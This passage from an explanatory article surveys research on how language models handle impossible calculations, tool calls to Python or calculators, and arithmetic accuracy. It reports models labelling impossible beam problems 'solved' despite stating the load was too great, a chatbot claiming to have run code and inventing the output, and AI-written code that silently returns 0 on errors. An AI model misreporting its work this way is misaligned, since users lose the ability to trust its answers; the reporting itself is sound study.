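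The interventions also gave mixed results. Strengthening both signals made Qwen3 models abstain more often, but in Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, similar changes shifted the internal signals but not the replies. In Qwen3 4B, the researchers also had to apply the change only when the knowledge probe detected a problem. Otherwise, the strongest changes made the model reject roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the problems it should have solved.

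### Impossible beams and disks

Some newer models write out the evidence that a question has no answer and then report that they have answered it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, found this with two engineering problems, one about a steel beam that collapses under too much load and one about a spinning disk that bursts if it turns too fast. Beyond these limits, the equations have no solution, just as no number c satisfies 0 × c = 7.

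The researchers calculated each limit by two independent methods and set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it. In a typical beam problem, the model had to find four quantities. Three do not depend on the stated load. The fourth is the bending moment left in the beam after the load is applied and removed, which has no value if the beam has collapsed. The model had to label its whole reply either "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, the researchers asked only for the limit, to check that the model could calculate it.

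These are the results for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Limits calculated accurately | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 |

None of the five models rejected a possible design. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including 32 in a further set, some of which were only 0.01 per cent beyond the limit. Anthropic's Opus 5 accepted beams with loads 10 to 30 per cent too high. Poor calculation can't explain Opus 5's mistakes, because the models' typical errors in calculating the limits were at most 0.014 per cent.

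In one case, the load was 2.211 times a reference value and the beam could carry only about 1.701 times that value. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, gave a bending moment anyway and labelled the problem "solved". Letting the model run Python made no detectable difference. With Python, it accepted 28 impossible designs, and in 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

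Yang and Wang next gave Opus 5 a new set of 40 impossible designs and asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. It rejected all 40 and accepted all 40 of the possible designs paired with them. When asked for full answers about the same impossible designs, it accepted 21, even though the prompt now told it to decline if any quantity had no valid value. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 impossible beams when asked only about feasibility.

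### Does the model know what it does not say?

Opus 5 wrote in its reply that the load on the beam at 2.211 is too great, so there is no need to infer that it recognised the problem without saying so. Gemini's replies are harder to interpret. In the same experiment, none of the full answers in which it accepted an impossible beam gave the limit. Its success on the feasibility question shows that it could have made the comparison, but not that it did so while writing the full answer. Yang and Wang caution that their observations are about replies, not beliefs.

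The answer format partly explains why models accept impossible problems. A single label for four quantities forces a model to choose between approving one impossible answer and discarding three good ones. On the original 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 with the ordinary instructions, 10 when told to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each quantity had its own label. But on new designs, separate labels gave no consistent improvement. If the model were accepting impossible beams to keep its valid answers, asking for more valid answers should also have made it reject fewer, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 when the researchers asked only for the impossible quantity to 18 of 20 when they added three valid ones.

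Telling models how their answers will be scored also changes their replies. The researchers told some models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and still accepted every possible one. But the same instruction made Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of the 20 possible beams.

The prompt format could also have affected the replies that Du and Hu classified. All their prompts began with "Answer concisely", which discourages a chain of thought and suggests that a short answer exists. A prompt that mentioned the possibility of an error might have produced quite different replies, as with the programs that fail.

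A model might also accept an impossible problem because it has read the problem differently. The beams had two sections of different strength that met at the middle support, and the original text did not say which strength to use there. The researchers followed the standard rule of using the weaker one. With the stronger one, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. When they added the rule to the text and stated that all the numbers were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 instead of none. It accepted the other 15, but in 13 of those replies it still stated that the load was too great. An unstated assumption therefore explains some of the failures but not most. For 7 ÷ 0, the corresponding assumption is the choice of convention.

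Probes may respond to a question's wording rather than to whether it has an answer. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026), an earlier paper by Du, paired "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" with a question about 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. A probe could separate those two by detecting the astronomical terms. In the later study, Du and Hu excluded such real-world quantities and balanced the lengths of the prompts. They also checked whether their signal simply tracked difficulty. It separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible questions from answerable ones.

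These checks do not remove the most obvious clue in 84 ÷ 0, the zero itself. A model's internal state will differ between prompts that end in "÷ 0" and prompts that end in "÷ 7", whether or not the model represents the first as having no value. Near misses such as 0 ÷ 84 and 84 ÷ 0.5 would help to distinguish detecting a zero from recognising that an expression has no value, but the study doesn't report results for them. A calculation, a heuristic or a memorised phrase would each probably produce an AUC close to 1 for plain division by zero.

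Two other kinds of prompt in the same study are more informative, because neither shows the division by zero explicitly. One is a request for the value of a trigonometric function at a point where it is undefined. The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine, so cot(−540°) is −1 ÷ 0, and Du and Hu report that one model answered 0. The other is a request for the inverse of a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. Finding the inverse of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) involves dividing by ad − bc. For the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), that is 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0, so the inverse doesn't exist.

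These two had the lowest average AUC of the 16 mathematical kinds. Across the eight models, AUC ranged from 0.674 to 0.870 for the trigonometric functions and from 0.552 to 0.958 for the matrices. The signal is much less reliable when a model has to work out that the divisor is zero, and for matrices three of the eight models did little better than chance. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored highest on matrices. It may have carried out the subtraction internally before writing anything, or it may have noticed that one row was a multiple of the other, which is a valid way to recognise that a matrix of this size has no inverse.

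## Chatbots that call a calculator or run code

Many chatbots can run a program while preparing a reply. If a chatbot answers "undefined" to "divide 7 by 3 × 4 − 12", the model may have produced the word in a single forward pass, worked out the divisor in a chain of thought, or used Python to attempt the division. The reply can be the same in all three cases.

Researchers usually withhold tools when they want to study the model itself, but someone using a chatbot often can't tell whether it ran code. *From Proof to Program* (2025) counted how often models used a code tool on mathematical problems chosen to encourage its use. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent. Weaker models often revealed that they had used code with phrases such as "one numerically finds", whereas GPT-5 replaced a derivation with the program's output without saying so.

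### A request that ends in an exception

A language model only produces tokens, so it needs a surrounding program to run anything. That program gives the model a list of its tools and instructions for requesting them, which the user normally doesn't see. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), for example, a model could request a calculation by writing "CALCULATOR:" followed by an expression and nothing else.

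With a Python tool, the request might go like this:

1. The user types "divide 7 by 3 × 4 − 12".
2. The model writes a tool call containing `print(7 / (3 * 4 - 12))`.
3. The surrounding program recognises the call and passes the code to Python.
4. Python works out that the bracket is 0 and raises ZeroDivisionError, with the message "division by zero".
5. The surrounding program adds the message to the text that the model reads.
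6. The model writes: "The divisor is 0, so the result is undefined."

Running code removes most of the difficulty of a disguised zero such as 3 × 4 − 12, because Python evaluates the expression instead of the model. The model only has to connect an error message about division by zero with the word "undefined", which is about as easy as answering 7 ÷ 0.

*CodeV* (2025) describes a system in which the model receives the error message and can either rewrite the code or continue without it. Rewriting makes sense after a typing mistake. But a division-by-zero error is the correct result, and a model that kept rewriting the code until it ran would replace that result with a wrong one.

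The idea of giving a language model a calculator or code interpreter predates today's chatbots. In 2023, Toolformer trained a language model to insert calls to tools, including a calculator, into its text, and program-aided language models wrote their solutions as code for an interpreter to run. Companies now supply much of the software for this. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API, which presents the tools to the model and manages its calls. Google has offered Gemini with code execution.

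### Mistakes before and after the calculation

The model may not call the tool at all. Wu and colleagues offered seven models a calculator and compared when they used it with when it would have helped. On squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits, the calculator would have corrected 656 of 1,000 answers from Mistral Small 3.1, but the model skipped it in 305 of those cases. On easier multiplications, Gemma 3 27B called the calculator every time, even when it didn't need to. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a Gemma 3 model never called the calculator under the prompt written for Qwen3 models, so the researchers changed the prompt.

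The model may also write the wrong expression. The user's request has no brackets, and copying it as `7 / 3 * 4 - 12` gives about −2.67 with no error message. According to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, small models with tools failed mostly by choosing the wrong tool or by writing incomplete expressions such as `45 * 67 * 89 *`.

Even a correct expression can produce an unhelpful result. JavaScript and NumPy return infinity for division by zero instead of an error, and rounding can turn a zero divisor into a tiny nonzero one. The model would then have to reject the tool's result to answer "undefined".

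Models often repeat a tool's answer even when it is plainly wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, including 50 divisions, and secretly altered the numbers that a code tool returned. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. On average, the models gave the altered number as their final answer in 35.5 per cent of cases. The rate was almost as high, at 33.5 per cent, on problems they had solved correctly without the tool.

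The models varied widely in how often they adopted the mildly altered results. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4 per cent of them, although it got 93.6 per cent of the problems right unaided. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9 per cent. Models adopted the same wrong output much less often when it came from the user instead of a tool, so they seem to give extra weight to tool output. Some models' reasoning included doubts about a result, and even the correct value, before they reported the wrong one.

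None of this work tested division by zero. Yang and colleagues altered only the output of programs that ran successfully, and asked for answers to three decimal places. Still, a model that accepts a number with the wrong sign may well accept "Infinity" or 0.

Other tools are known to fail without producing an error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes record-counting tools that, for instance, ignored a filter or returned only part of a list. Three versions of GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59.0 to 89.4 per cent of the affected runs.

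A model can also get a correct result from a calculator and still give a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for all 1,000 of Wu and colleagues' large squares and got none of them right. On a set of word problems with large numbers, requiring it to use the calculator corrected 10 of its wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong.

### Code that returns 0 instead of an error

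Sometimes the model's own code hides the division by zero:

```python
def safe_divide(a, b):
    try:
        return a / b
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0

print(safe_divide(7, 3 * 4 - 12))
```

Python raises the exception, the function catches it, and the program prints 0. The surrounding program passes this 0 to the model as an ordinary result. A programmer might have good reason to write such a function, for example to show 0 per cent on a sales page that has had no visitors, but 0 is the wrong answer to the user's question.

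It is not known how often language models write code like this for a zero divisor. The closest evidence covers hidden failures of all kinds. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files of code attributed to AI with 955 attributed to people, matched by programming language and size. An automatic scanner looked for code that conceals failures, such as a function that reports success after an error. It flagged exception handling 263 times in the AI-attributed files and 185 times in the others. Serious findings of all kinds averaged 0.435 per file for AI and 0.242 for people.

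Parris suggests that training is the cause, because people rating a model's code may penalize a crash more than a wrong result, but the study doesn't test this explanation. It also relies on Parris's own scanner, which can't determine whether hiding a particular error was reasonable, and the two groups of files may have served different purposes. AI and human code were about equal on functions that return ambiguous empty values. The results make it plausible that models write functions like `safe_divide` more often than people do, but don't establish it.

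### Accuracy with and without tools

In 2024, people often used long multiplication to show what chatbots couldn't do. Yuntian Deng reported in an interview for the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and that o1 struggled beyond nine digits. With a calculator, even models that anyone can download can now solve such problems easily. Wu and colleagues tested models on squaring numbers that averaged 22 digits. One version of Qwen3 30B used the optional calculator every time and got 95 per cent of the squares right.

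Models without tools have also improved, but they still made mistakes with long numbers in 2026 tests. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model without a code tool, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or miscopying the result.

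The unaided models' mistakes followed a pattern. In 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. These look like slips in column addition, although the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses that method internally.

Small models can make arithmetic errors that are hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models without tools on multiplication problems of up to three digits by four digits. The models got between 25 and 61 per cent right. Qwen3.5 2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1 per cent on average, and when the tens digit was wrong, that digit was usually off by an even number. An error this small can hide a division by zero. For example, if a model's value for 37 × 43 is too large by 20, then 7 ÷ (37 × 43 − 1,591) comes out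 as 0.35 instead of undefined.

On easier problems, strong models have less to gain from a tool. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* compared models with and without a calculator and Python on basic tasks such as addition, sorting and division by nonzero numbers:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 89.7% |
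| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 74.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The 14 models in Yang and colleagues' newer group averaged 85.3 per cent without tools, and four scored at least 93 per cent.

A tool helps less when the hard part is choosing the calculation. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT without tools gave wrong answers in about a third of trials on 48 medical calculations. In that study, calculators built for each task were more accurate than a general code tool. With a general tool, the model has to supply the medical formula itself, and Python doesn't check whether the formula is right.

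### The ORCA benchmark

The best-known test of everyday calculations looks much worse for chatbots. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, in *The ORCA Benchmark*, put 500 questions about subjects such as finance, health and physics to five chatbots in October 2025. They used the companies' own interfaces, as an ordinary user would:

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
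| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

Four of the seven authors work at Omni Calculator, and a fifth gives a company email address. The correct answers came from the company's online calculators, and the company has an interest in showing that chatbots are a poor substitute for them.

An answer was marked correct only if it matched Omni's displayed figure after rounding, so a body mass index of 31.8 was wrong when Omni gave 31.9. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7 per cent of the errors. Some questions also depended on an unstated formula. One asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy weighing 3 kg, which Omni estimated by dividing the puppy's weight by its age in weeks and multiplying by 52.

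Real failures of arithmetic made up 33.4 per cent of the errors. For example, $50,000 deposited at 5 per cent a year, compounded weekly, grows to $53,892.27 after 18 months, but ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65. One line of Python would have given the right answer, but Herambourg and colleagues don't report whether any of the chatbots ran code. The scores therefore describe the products as people used them in late 2025, and can't be used to separate a model's own arithmetic from its use of tools.

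Every ORCA question has a single numerical answer, so the benchmark does not test division by zero. It also gives no credit for declining to answer. When ChatGPT-5 replied that a quantity in an engineering question was "not determinable", the researchers marked the reply as a refusal because they had a formula for the quantity.

### What the combined system does, and what a user can tell

A chatbot that passes 7 ÷ (3 × 4 − 12) to Python is computing by any reasonable definition, just as a bookkeeper who uses a calculator for every sum still produces calculated accounts. The Python interpreter works out the divisor and checks whether it is zero, and it would do the same for numbers nobody has ever written down. The model predicts tokens to turn the request into an expression and the result into a sentence.

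Using a calculator doesn't show that the model can't compute alone. Posch (2026), in *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly*, calls it "statistically impossible" for a language model to get a random series of calculations right. The unaided scores above contradict that, at least for short problems, and they are better evidence of the model's own ability than its results with a calculator.

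A system that combines a model with Python is less reliable than Python alone. Suppose the model does each of three things correctly 98 per cent of the time: calling the tool when it should, writing the right expression and reporting the result faithfully. If any error makes the answer wrong, the system is right in about 94 per cent of cases, even though Python never makes a mistake.

A user can't rely on a chatbot to say which process produced its answer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked for the result of some code. The chatbot replied "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and then made up the output. Other chatbots said, correctly, that they couldn't run code. An answer that doesn't mention a tool may still have come from one, because the software around a model can detect a sum and send it to a calculator,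 as Posch describes.

Some chatbots display a record of the tool call, which is much better evidence that code ran. The record doesn't prove that the answer came from the code, since models sometimes answer without using the output, as Opus 5 did with some of the impossible beams and disks. A developer can test this further by switching the tools off and asking again.

A user without that access can still try disguised zeros made with large random numbers, along with near misses. Consistently correct answers would be strong evidence that the chatbot works out the divisor somewhere, but they wouldn't show whether it does so in the model's layers, in a hidden chain of thought or in Python.
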